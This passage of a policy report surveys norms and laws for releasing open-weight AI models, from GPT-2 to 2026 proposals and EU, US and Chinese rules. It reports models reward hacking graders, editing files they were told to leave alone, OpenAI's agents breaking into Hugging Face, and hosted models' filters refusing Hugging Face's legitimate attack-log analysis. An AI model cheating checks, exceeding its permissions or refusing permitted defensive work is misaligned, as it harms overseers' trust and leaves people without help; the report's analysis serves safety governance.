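Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to the best of Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as its reason for delaying a weights release. Wagner saw this as a sign that the management of open-weight risks in China was "becoming more sophisticated". Wagner has ties to Z.ai, because Concordia AI wrote a risk framework with the company, but the claim about precedent is specific and nobody seems to have produced an earlier example. A company that has delayed one release for safety will find it harder to say that delays are impractical.

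The argument against the delay is that it could change little. Z.ai announced the length of the hold before the assessments were finished, and it published no result that would have led it to keep the weights private. Two weeks was long enough to improve the model's refusals, but other people removed those within days, and it was too short for most outside evaluations. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so anyone with enough processors and suitable training environments could have started a similar run on them, a situation Mowshowitz predicted when DeepSeek released R1.

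Both views can be right, because Wagner is describing a change in what a Chinese company thinks it owes the public, while the objections are about how much protection this hold gave. The published evidence suggests it gave little. A hold of the same length would have been more useful if Z.ai had said beforehand which findings would extend it and had also withheld Flash.

### Whether the run was careless

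There is some evidence that Z.ai ran the training carefully, and no published source shows that it was careless. A separate grading agent checked that each task was solvable before scoring the model's work. Z.ai built the graders without showing them the reference solutions, and it trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. The company also studied the model's attempts at reward hacking and tried to prevent them. In its published security tests, Z.ai limited internet access so that the model couldn't look up answers.

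A grader can pass these checks, accepting a correct solution and rejecting an unfinished one, and still accept a cheat, as the simple grader in the dates example would. Someone has to try cheating to find this out. Z.ai may have done so as part of its work on reward hacking, but it has not said how often the model cheated during training or how many environments it had to repair. It also used agents to build environments and, for some tasks, the reward signals, because its developers could not build enough themselves. This saves a great deal of time but means that fewer people look at each task.

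The timing proves little about whether the run was rushed. news.baeke.info's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3* (2026) says that the release followed a month of scaling on systems Z.ai had built for GLM-5.2, so although a month is short, much of the preparation was already done. The company's surprise at the model's hacking ability is more concerning, because it means that Z.ai's forecast of its own run was wrong. This can happen even when a developer runs every planned check. Z.ai has not said when it noticed how fast the ability was growing, or whether it considered stopping the run then.

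Irregular found that GLM-5.3 reproduced remembered code despite an explicit rule against it, which is the closest thing to a sign of a bad training run. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on remembered code, but no rule forbade it in those tests. Without the same test on GLM-5.2, it is impossible to tell whether the extra training caused GLM-5.3 to break the rule.

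## Release norms from GPT-2 to 2026

Z.ai decided for itself how long to hold back GLM-5.3, who would test it and when it was ready. No shared rule covered these decisions, although people have been proposing such rules since 2019. The proposals differ over who decides, what should delay or stop a release, what evidence is needed, and what happens if one developer goes ahead regardless.

### GPT-2 and a student's copy

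In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text predictor with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version with 117 million. It feared people would use the full model for spam, fake news and fake accounts. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right, but it expected the field to need publication norms eventually. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

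OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest model to the largest. Each release was irreversible, but it gave OpenAI and outside researchers a few months to see what people did with a weaker model before a stronger one came out. OpenAI alone decided when to release the next model, and it did not say in advance what findings would stop it from doing so. It knew that other researchers could build the same model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first.

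Connor Leahy, then a student, was one of those who tried to replicate GPT-2. Google lent the processors for free, and Leahy spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on the rest. In June 2019 Leahy announced a plan to publish the copy on 1 July, in a long essay that invited readers to find a mistake in the reasoning. Leahy talked with OpenAI's staff for an hour but didn't change the plan. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, then argued that somebody would eventually build a dangerous model, and that by then researchers needed to be used to waiting when one of them raised a safety concern. Unlike earlier arguments, this one hardly depended on whether GPT-2 itself was dangerous. Six days after the first essay, Leahy published *The Hacker Learns to Trust* and kept the model private.

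Leahy gave up little by keeping the GPT-2 copy private, because it was poor. *Addendum*, Leahy's note on the copy's quality, reports that GPT-2 scored 8.6 and the copy 109 on one standard test of text prediction, where lower is better. Leahy thought the copy wrote worse than even the small version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had already published. Someone might still have used it as a shortcut to a better copy, and publishing it would have undermined Leahy's message. Commenters called the decision symbolic, and Leahy agreed. The episode is good evidence that argument can persuade someone to respect a norm, but weak evidence that people will do so when it means giving up something valuable.

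The norm did not stop Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, from publishing their own version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters in August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the original.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several people can take an irreversible step, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Suppose ten developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one publishes it. Talking to others first, as Leahy did, helps because it makes the judgements less independent and lets the optimist hear the objections.

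### Review boards and company policies

In May 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, proposed making such conversations routine. Under their plan, a developer would announce which models it could share and what research it most wanted. A researcher would reply with a two- or three-page proposal covering the goal, the access needed and a plan for handling ethical and security risks. At least three members of a review board, including the developer, would assess it, and the board would recommend approving, rejecting or deferring the request. The developer would keep the final say, but everyone would know if it overruled the board.

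Liang and colleagues expected release norms to develop from many specific decisions, each about one researcher, one model and one kind of access, and they deliberately didn't say what a good release policy would be. Deciding case by case suits questions that are hard to answer in general. But the review board they proposed would handle only research access, so a developer that published its weights to everyone would have no reason to consult it.

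In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some future models would be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first, and that developers should seek the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving selected researchers deeper access. Developers would decide after a thorough risk assessment, including what others could do by fine-tuning the model. Seger and colleagues also wanted governments to oversee open models and enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough. Of the proposals up to then, theirs most clearly addressed how to deal with a developer that ignores the norm, though it depended on governments that had not yet agreed to act.

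Companies meanwhile wrote their own frontier safety policies, which became common after a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes these policies as if-then commitments, in which a company promises to apply stated safeguards if a model crosses a stated level of dangerous ability. For open-weight models, the only strong safeguard is often not to publish the weights. Zhang adds that it is unclear whether companies would keep these commitments under pressure.

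OpenAI followed its own policy in July 2025 by delaying its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety testing, including malicious fine-tuning. It released the model in August. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. Those models may have been just as safe to release. But OpenAI's delay could protect the public only from gpt-oss, and OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open-weight models would have looked different if DeepSeek and Alibaba had published first.

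### Openness in tiers

The same three researchers, from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, had set out a fuller proposal in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). They found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should publish weights. Meta, for example, had published Llama 4 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. They also compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with DeepSeek's updated R1. Anthropic had flagged Opus 4 as potentially posing a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. R1 scored higher on a general index of ability and was free to download. A general index doesn't measure weapons risk, so the comparison doesn't show that R1 was as dangerous, but it illustrates how much the release of a model's weights depends on which company built it.

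Özcan and colleagues propose basing the degree of access to a model on the evidence that it is safe. The four steps below simplify their proposal.

| Evidence about the model | Access |
|---|---|
| Low risk under a credible standard | Anyone can download the weights |
| Above a safety threshold, but with clear scientific value | Verified researchers can download the weights |
| Too risky to hand over | Researchers can use the model in a controlled environment, without the weights |
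| No safe way to release it | No release |

AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. Developers would apply them, and governments would eventually enforce them. The evidence could be a safety case, the structured argument that OpenAI later proposed for training runs. Formal international standards could follow, but the researchers expect them to take too long to rely on alone.

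The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is demanding because tests are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. Zhang cites Anthropic's statement in February 2026 that even extensive evaluations could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had full access to its model, so the developer of an equally capable open-weight model would struggle to rule this out too. If applied strictly, the tiers would keep the strongest models closed for as long as testing stays this uncertain. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never be safe enough for any open tier.

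Restricting downloads to verified researchers doesn't prevent the weights from leaking. Özcan and colleagues take the idea from medical archives such as UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to sensitive data. Meta tried something similar in February 2023, when it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied. Somebody posted them publicly about a week later. A single leak can make the weights available to anyone, so the controlled environment is much safer for a model that must not spread. However, it costs more because somebody has to run it, and it rules out some research that needs the weights themselves.

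### Thinking Machines' two questions

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) is by Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open-weight models and sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. The company asks whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready, meaning the organisations that would have to defend themselves against misuse. Readiness includes patching systems early, catching attacks in progress and having good defensive tools. Because defences can improve, a model the company holds back today might be safe to publish later.

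The company applied this thinking to Inkling and Inkling-Small. It tested them in three ways:

- Its own staff tested what the models knew about dangerous subjects and whether they could put it to use, how they handled misuse with tools, and how they responded to harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes in 17 languages.
- Four outside organisations had access before the release. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable people, FAR.AI tested help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.
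- A fine-tuning study tried to bring out the worst the models could do.

Thinking Machines reports that Inkling's results in the company's own tests were in line with those of other open-weight models, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add material risk. The company also considered whether Inkling might make it easier to cause harms that were already possible, since the model handles images and sound and is easy to customise. This is a sensible addition to a marginal-risk test, because two models can have the same score even when one is much easier for a beginner to use.

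Thinking Machines' assessment gave much more weight to the question about the model than to the one about the ecosystem. The company had found little added risk, so it had less need to show that defenders were ready. *Inkling* (2026) announced the model on 15 July with the weights already available, but the company did not explain its policy until 31 July.

For more capable models, the policy describes several stages of access. Selected defenders might use the model first, then the public through a monitored service, before the weights are released to everyone. A fine-tuning service can come in between, letting customers change the model substantially while the company keeps the weights, monitors use and can cut off access. By contrast, no step in GPT-2's staged release could be reversed.

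The next model partly followed this approach. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that customers could use and fine-tune the model through Tinker while the weights stayed closed. The company intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing finished. Like Z.ai in August, it set the release date before it had the test results. A week is enough for testers who already had the model to finish, but it leaves little time to learn from customers or for defenders to fix anything.

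Thinking Machines says the policy is not a complete release standard. The company has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, what should stop the process, or how to measure readiness. To support research on measuring readiness, its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits per project. One suggested topic is whether fine-tuning can improve a model's defensive skills while adding little to its offensive ones. Until the company settles these questions, it is the only judge of whether it has followed the policy.

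### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, has more structure. It asks developers to weigh four things together:

- The deployment environment is where and how people will run the model. With open weights, this could be anywhere, with no monitoring at all.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm, from malicious users to accidents.
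- The enabling capability is what the model makes possible. Developers should measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, since the released model's behaviour can be much milder.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what resilience can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula for this and ask for an overall judgement, but they say that an ability acceptable in a closed model can be too dangerous in an open-weight one.

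They explain why by distinguishing ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups, and pointing out that ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has altered. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing starts. Otherwise a developer could test against a lone beginner, find little danger, and present the result as if it applied to every attacker.

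The judgement puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has altered the model, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer can offer restricted or staged access, for example by hosting the model while deciding whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. The red and yellow lines come from a companion framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab, and cover hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Oddly, Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their own list of risks for open-weight models.

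Under Tse and colleagues' resilience test, the same model may be acceptable in one society and not in another, depending on how resilient each is. But published weights reach every society at once. A developer in a country with strong cyber defences could put its model in the green zone by considering only its own country's defences. To be consistent, it would have to consider the least prepared places where people could use the model to do serious harm, but the framework doesn't say this.

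Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation for releases that exceed the best closed models, standard evaluation for those that match them, and simplified evaluation for those well below. A model with the same dangerous ability would therefore get less scrutiny as closed models improve. A simplified evaluation might also leave out the thorough tests a developer needs to tell whether an altered version crosses a yellow line. Tse and colleagues partly correct for this by asking developers to review the cumulative effect of successive releases.

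Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 is a poor example of staged release for a framework that Z.ai helped to write. The delay came three months before the framework, so it can't be evidence that a company followed the framework when doing so was against its interests.

### How the norms compare

| Norm | Who decides | What delays or stops a release | Evidence | If one developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
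| GPT-2's staged release, 2019 | OpenAI | Concern about misuse, with no set limit | How people used the smaller versions | Others can publish a copy |
| Liang and colleagues, 2022 | The developer, advised by a board | A weak proposal or poor plan for handling risks | A research proposal and at least three reviews | The board has no power over it |
| Seger and colleagues, 2023 | The developer, with government oversight | Risks that outweigh the benefits | Risk assessment, including fine-tuned versions | Governments could step in |
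| Özcan and colleagues, 2025 | The developer, using standards from safety institutes | Crossing a safety threshold | Credible evidence that the risk is under control | Nothing, until governments enforce the standards |
| Thinking Machines, 2026 | The company | Material added risk, or defenders who aren't ready | Internal, outside and fine-tuning tests | Its release raises the baseline for everyone |
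| Tse and colleagues, 2026 | The developer | A yellow or red line | Worst-case tests and comparison with existing models | Others must review whether their thresholds still fit |

In every row, the developer makes the decision, at least at first. The evidence has become much better since 2019, when OpenAI had little to go on beyond its own expectations and what people did with a small model. The last column has improved much less. People can shame a developer that breaks a voluntary norm, and customers or investors may care about that, but shaming the developer doesn't recover weights that have already been released.

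### One model under three policies

The differences between the three current proposals are easier to see with an example. Suppose a company takes its last public model and gives it a long reinforcement-learning run. Before publishing the weights, it gets these invented results:

- After malicious fine-tuning, the model breaks into a small, badly defended test network in three attempts out of ten. The best existing open-weight model, treated the same way, manages two, and the best closed models manage six.
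- In biology, it is level with existing open-weight models.
- On tasks that are impossible to do honestly, it edits a file it has been told to leave alone in 3% of attempts.

None of the proposals gives a number for hacking ability, so suppose also that safety institutes have agreed on a limit of one successful attempt in four, and that exceeding such a limit also counts as crossing a yellow line.

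Under the tiers of Özcan and colleagues, the model is over the limit, so the company can't publish the weights for everyone. It could let verified researchers download them or offer access in a controlled environment. Another public model is nearly as good at hacking, but the company still has to show that its own model is safe.

Thinking Machines would ask whether succeeding in three attempts out of ten instead of two adds material risk. Inkling passed because its results resembled those of other open-weight models, and this model does somewhat better than them. The company would probably offer it through a monitored service, give defenders a head start, and reconsider later. But it could also decide that the difference is small and publish the weights, which the policy would not clearly forbid.

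Under Tse and colleagues' proposal, the model is in the yellow zone, so the company would restrict or stage the release. The three proposals give different results when circumstances change, even though they seem to agree here.

| What changes | Özcan and colleagues | Thinking Machines | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Verified researchers only | Monitored service first | Yellow zone, so restricted or staged |
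| A rival publishes weights that succeed four times in ten | Still over the limit | Probably publish | Still yellow, though the added risk is small |
| Defenders fix most of the weaknesses the model exploits | Restricted until the institutes change the limit | Probably publish | May move to green |
| Fine-tuning lets the model guide a novice through making a biological weapon | No open release | No open release | Red zone, so suspended |

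The proposals agree about the extreme case but disagree about intermediate cases, which make up most real decisions. The rival's release is the most informative change, because the fixed limit and the marginal test then give opposite answers. The framework includes both but doesn't specify which takes precedence.

The example model breaks an instruction in 3% of attempts, but this would not change the release decision under any of the three approaches. Thinking Machines is the most likely to notice it, because it hired Apollo Research to look for this kind of behaviour, but its policy sets no rate that would stop a release. Tse and colleagues treat flaws that spread to other applications as an accident risk, so their framework could cover the result, though they set no limit for it either. Their zones depend mainly on what a model can do for an attacker. The example model could therefore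 be judged on its hacking ability and released with a habit it learned in a careless run.

### Norms for the training run

Most of these norms start when a developer has a finished model and wants to release it. Tse and colleagues start earliest, before training begins, when they want developers to filter hazardous material out of the data and estimate how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. They say this estimate should influence how large a model to build and how much to spend on safety training.

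They also ask developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change in training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use or form of release. Under that rule, Z.ai couldn't have relied on GLM-5.2's results for GLM-5.3 just because the two share a base model. The rule would also stop a developer from testing an early version, training it further with a new reinforcement-learning method and then releasing it without repeating the tests. But further training with the same method might not count as a material change, even though the o3 results suggest that it can matter a great deal.

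Repeating tests can reveal a fault, but it doesn't check how the training run was done. None of the three proposals requires a developer to try cheating its own graders, report how many environments were broken, read a sample of passing attempts or say what its monitors caught. A company could meet the release conditions in all three even if nobody had monitored the run. Tse and colleagues come closest when they recommend that model documentation disclose whether safety monitoring reads the full chain of thought or only the final answer, but that disclosure covers the finished model rather than the training run.

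Some developers volunteer a little of this information. Thinking Machines says that it trained Inkling 2 Small on hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks, and that many had a grader that scored the model's approach as well as whether the code passed. Such a grader might have detected that OpenAI's agent submitted a copy of a package it was supposed to recreate. The company also tested early versions on real work, under another name, in a coding tool called OpenCode. These checks are useful, but the company describes them as ways to improve the model and doesn't make the release depend on them.

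Separate norms apply to training. OpenAI, for example, proposed safety documentation after pausing some of its own runs, but the proposal dealt with what happens inside a laboratory and set no conditions for publishing the resulting weights. Norms for training and for release have developed separately, much as research on reward hacking and the dispute over publication did before R1.

The oldest of these proposals for a shared process, by Liang and colleagues, counts papers, training code and data among the things a developer releases, because others can use them to build a model. This idea could connect the proposals, since by the same reasoning a developer that publishes weights could also release evidence about its environments and graders, at least to reviewers. Publishing every environment and grader would be risky because faulty environments could end up in someone else's training run,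 but a board that keeps them confidential would avoid most of that problem.

### What the law requires

No law requires developers to follow the practices described so far. The laws now in force mostly require documentation and disclosure. On weapons and hacking risks, Zhang likewise observes that governments have enforced transparency more than they have prescribed technical measures.

#### The European Union

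The EU's AI Act gives open models a partial exemption. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines disqualify a licence that requires some users to obtain a separate commercial licence. Kimi K3's licence, which requires certain businesses to sign an agreement with Moonshot AI, therefore seems not to qualify, while the MIT licence of GLM-5.3 Flash should.

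The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A common estimate is that pretraining takes six operations per active parameter per token. Thinking Machines says that Inkling has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold. By the same estimate, the base model of DeepSeek-R1, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, used about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek-R1, which started much of the present debate, would therefore have kept its exemption unless the Commission had designated it individually.

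A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet these duties. It lists loss of control among the systemic risks, alongside hacking, manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. Developers who follow it also assess risk throughout a model's life, with lighter evaluations at set points during development, so the Code covers part of the training run as well as the release. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open weights are so hard to monitor, the Code encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users.

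Tse and colleagues explain that someone who significantly changes a model's generality, abilities or systemic risk also counts as its provider, and so can become responsible for it. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model. That might cover a company that gives a public base model a very large reinforcement-learning run, but it would miss almost everyone who removes a model's refusals, because that takes far less computing.

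The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order can be effective for a closed model, but a developer that has released open weights can do little more than take down the download page, because it doesn't control the copies people have already downloaded.

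#### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. The total includes later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning by the developer. This matters more as post-training grows, because a long run could push an existing base model over the limit. Inkling's pretraining used about a ninth of the limit.

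The law has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes offering the weights for download. A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and its transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The developer chooses the thresholds in its framework, and the law doesn't let the state forbid a release. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

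SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These rules come closer to covering a run like OpenAI's than any of the three release proposals do, but they apply only when the possible harm is catastrophic, so they wouldn't cover a model that merely cheats on programming tests.

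New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer ran the tests it committed to in its framework, which outsiders can't do now. The audits will help with rushed reinforcement-learning runs only if the frameworks include commitments about training.

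Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. This would matter more for open weights than for closed models, because developers cannot recall weights once they are published. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could observe training runs in progress. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. That could include harm from a fault that training left in published weights, though a court would have to decide how much blame belongs to the person who ran or altered the copy.

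Federal policy has otherwise favoured openness. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-weight models and lets developers decide whether to publish. The National Institute of Standards and Technology offers developers a voluntary risk management framework.

#### China

The rules that matter most for the strongest open-weight models are China's. The government's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, whether the model is open or closed, but not to someone who runs a private copy of the weights. Özcan and colleagues found that the measures focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

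TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, gives more specific advice in its AI safety governance framework. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities of using a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. The framework is only guidance, and users can ignore a list of prohibited uses just as they can ignore a licence. Özcan and colleagues cite the reported use of Meta's models by Chinese military researchers, which Meta's licence forbade.

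## The arguments for open and for closed release

The law mostly lets developers decide whether to publish weights, so each side tries to persuade developers. Each side also tries to persuade governments to change the law or leave it alone. The dispute became unusually public in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face. By the end of the month, companies and their employees had published two open letters and several replies.

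### The industry letter

The first letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on 24 July. NVIDIA's copy lists 25 original signatories, including Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google, Amazon and OpenAI signed later, and by 3 August the list had more than 270 names. Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that declined to sign.

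The signatories argue that open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one, that competition lowers costs, and that customers who run their own models aren't locked in to one supplier. They admit "real and distinct risks", because a developer can't control published weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They ask the government to widen access to computing, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

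The letter gives little guidance on any particular release. Its signatories don't specify the level of ability at which a developer should keep weights private, who should test a model first, or for how long. That helps explain how OpenAI and Google could sign while selling mostly closed models. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, called the letter cheap talk because the companies gave up nothing by signing it.

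### What the companies want and what they sell

On 27 July, NVIDIA launched an alliance to build open security tools. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the company asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", though it adds that the world needs closed models too. NVIDIA sells chips, so it gains from every additional model that people run, as Axios points out in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suggests that NVIDIA also benefits if many companies train and run models, because none may then be strong enough to design its own chips. Artzi is a Cornell professor who relies on open models for research and discloses a job at Google DeepMind.

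OpenAI has given different reasons for releasing open models at different times. In an email of October 2022, quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed releasing a small open model, partly because a release "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it said in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) that it wanted AI to be "available to the many".

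Two days before the industry letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson said that open source was part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework that the company hadn't spelled out. Days later OpenAI signed the letter. Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese digest of a POLITICO interview, reported that by October Altman wanted limits and tests for frontier models only. He opposed licences for models one or two generations behind, even if leaving them unlicensed led to some bad things.

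Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's position on 27 July. Anthropic has never called for a ban on open-weight models, Amodei wrote, and stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei asked for three other measures:

- The United States should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.
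- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release.

These measures would also benefit Anthropic's business. The first two would slow its Chinese competitors, and cheap open models could reduce what it can charge. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the company was valued at $965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

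David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warns of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. Mowshowitz replies that the usual proposals burden the leading companies and exempt everyone else. But Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two companies wanted government reviews to cover lagging competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI. Neither competitor is a start-up, but a legal threshold low enough to include them might also include a growing open-weight developer. The strength of Sacks's objection therefore depends on where a law sets its threshold.

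### Independence from a few suppliers

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) that only open weights can let users truly own an AI. If AI becomes central to the economy, he writes, that ownership could separate "free yeomen" from "corporate serfs". Anthropic's customers saw a small example of the risk of not owning a model in June, when US export controls took Fable 5 offline for 18 days, which no government could have done to copies on thousands of private servers.

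Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argues more broadly that wide access protects against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Altman likewise counts concentrated power, justified in the name of safety, as one of two ways AI could go badly wrong, the other being loss of control.

Artzi's doubt is about money. Open-source software is built with donated labour, but every new model also needs hardware and electricity that somebody has to buy. If Chinese laboratories have distilled American models, closed developers have paid part of that cost. Someone who leaves OpenAI's service for a downloaded GLM or Kimi model can keep that version, but still depends on a company for the next one and perhaps, as Artzi suspects, on Chinese industrial policy.

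Mowshowitz thinks that publishing dangerous models would eventually make people less free. Once anyone can run such a model, a government that wants to prevent disasters has to watch what people do with their computers, which would be unnecessary if the model had not been released.

How much independence open weights provide depends on how much a lag of a few months matters to the user. A hospital or a small software company can manage with the best model from a few months ago. But an army or an AI laboratory may gain its advantage from having the best model before anyone else, and publishing a weaker one does little to spread that advantage. Alexander notes that having the weights lets people use a model but does not make them a frontier laboratory if they lack a laboratory's computing power.

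### Safety research by outsiders

Outsiders could retrain open-weight models and examine their internal activity, which let them study whether cheating leads to wider misbehaviour. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

The letter's signatories also compare open weights with open-source software, which many people can inspect and improve. The comparison only partly holds, because nobody can find a mistake in a model by reading its trillions of numbers, as a programmer can by reading source code. A programmer can also submit a correction that reaches users in the next update, whereas a repaired model helps only those who replace their copy. Amodei disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks they are at least as likely to make it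 harder.

A company could also let researchers examine a model's internals without publishing it. Mowshowitz credits Neil Chowdhury with a recent version of this proposal, and warns against sending out download links, the mistake Meta made with the first LLaMA. Outsiders have had little access of this kind so far. Even after the July incident, OpenAI let three researchers work at its offices for only six days.

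Researchers don't always need the most capable model. Most of the reward-hacking experiments by outsiders used models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. Those experiments are a good reason to keep publishing the weights of capable models, but a weaker reason to publish those of the most capable one, unless researchers want to test whether larger models behave differently.

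### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

After the July break-in, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first sent the log to leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier version of Opus. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the attackers' data and the credentials in the log on its own systems.

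NVIDIA presents this as proof that defenders need open models. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, as saying that they let the team work "without asking anyone's permission". Sacks concluded that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese ones perform. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure, writing that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready before an attack.

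A closed provider could solve the problem of refusals by giving approved security teams a version with fewer filters. It would have to approve the teams in advance, because a team in the middle of an attack can't wait for approval. It is harder for a closed provider to let teams keep their data on their own machines, as they can with open weights.

The case also suggests roughly how capable a defender's model has to be. GLM-5.2 could make sense of a long attack log even though it was well behind the best closed models at building attacks. This supports publishing models of roughly that level, but it is weak evidence that a stronger model would help defenders more than attackers.

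The balance between attack and defence probably differs between fields. A software company can often repair a flaw within days or weeks of learning about it, and a model can help to find the flaw. Amodei worries more about biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if it went as well as the American COVID-19 vaccine programme. He wants to settle such questions by testing models before release, but these tests can measure only how much a model helps an attacker. Defence depends on vaccines, laboratories and how fast people install updates.

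### Greenblatt's estimate

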